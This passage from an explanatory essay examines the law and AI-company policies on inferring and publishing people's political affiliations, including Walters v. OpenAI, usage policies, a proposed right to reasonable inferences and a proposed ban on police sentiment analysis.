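The last two points helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had generated a false accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. A Georgia court ruled for the company, partly because ChatGPT had warned the user about possible errors and the user had not believed the accusation. A reader of the Clear Skies site has no such reason to doubt the label, because the owner publishes it as his own statement. If visitors had supplied the names instead, Section 230, a 1996 law, would protect him from most claims over what they wrote.

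American law also offers little protection when somebody acts on the label. Federal law bars employers from discriminating by religion, which could help hill_repeats, but it does not bar private employers from discriminating by politics. Some states and the District of Columbia restrict political discrimination by private employers.

### What AI companies forbid

The companies whose models could compile such a list have their own rules, and OpenAI's are stricter than American law. Its October 2025 usage policies prohibit classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". They also forbid profiling people using private or sensitive information without their authorisation. The Clear Skies site would break the first rule whether or not the posts were public.

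Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans inferring political opinions or union membership from biometric data, in wording close to the AI Act's. Its rules on text are less specific. They forbid scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent, and tracking their communications without consent. Google's generative AI policy prohibits tracking or monitoring people without consent. An owner could argue that reading old public posts once is not tracking.

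A user who breaks a company's policy may lose their account, and OpenAI has closed the accounts of users who sought help with monitoring tools. The policy gives the listed person no right to see, correct or delete anything, because it is an agreement between the company and its customer. Enforcement also depends on noticing the purpose of a request, and models seldom refuse to guess someone's politics.

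Licences for downloadable models vary. Meta's terms for Llama forbid inferring sensitive information about people without the rights or consent that the law requires, so they add little protection where the law requires neither. Some Qwen models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what people use them for.

### Proposals for reform

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences in 2019, before most of the European rulings described above. They argued that data-protection law gave people much less control over conclusions drawn about them than over facts they supplied themselves. The right would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify, when organisations use them for important decisions.

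Before making such inferences, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge an unreasonable result. The owner of the Clear Skies site would probably fail at the first step, where he would have to defend using an electric car as a sign of protest. He would also have to give a reason for naming private citizens and publish error rates from people whose membership he knew.

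The reliability requirement would help harbour_wren most. It would do less for Marta because her label is true. Her protection depends on the judgement that nobody should infer her politics for this purpose, and critics can fairly ask who makes that judgement. People reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a newspaper should infer a politician's hidden loyalties. A duty to justify every conclusion in advance could also burden reporters and researchers as well as data brokers, and companies would object to revealing methods they regard as trade secrets. Mainz would probably object to any regulation of the inference itself, but a government could accept his view and still regulate publication and use.

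*Stop the Chill*, published by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), addresses only the police. It asks Congress to ban any law-enforcement agency that receives federal money from buying or using AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations' online speech. The group distinguishes this from following a suspect's public posts. It argues that small staffs and crude software once limited mass monitoring, and that scanning everybody flags opinions rather than actions. Because the ban is tied to federal money, it would cover many state and local forces that Congress could not command directly.

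Some of the group's evidence does not fully support its claim that this surveillance is already happening. It describes the Postal Service's monitoring in 2021 as AI-enabled, but the inspector general's findings concerned keyword searches. It also cites a 2025 call by Immigration and Customs Enforcement for contractors to analyse whether posts are positive, neutral or negative, but this shows only that the agency wanted to buy the service. These cases do support the narrower point that agencies have sought the capability under presidents of both parties.

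Police would object that broad scanning can reveal a planned attack before they have a suspect. A ban could allow searches for explicit threats, but lawmakers would have to distinguish these from searches for hostile opinions, and software often confuses threats with opinions. States might also challenge the funding condition, since the Supreme Court requires such conditions to be clear, related to the purpose of the money and not coercive.

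The ban's wording matters more for inferred affiliation, because sentiment analysis usually means deciding whether a text is positive or negative, and a program that labelled people "probable members of Clear Skies" might not count. A force that looked up 5,000 names from an activist website would not be scanning a whole population either, so the ban would not have affected the process that led to Öztürk's arrest. A rule that covered that process would have to restrict recording people's inferred affiliations, whatever tool the agency used and however many people it looked up.
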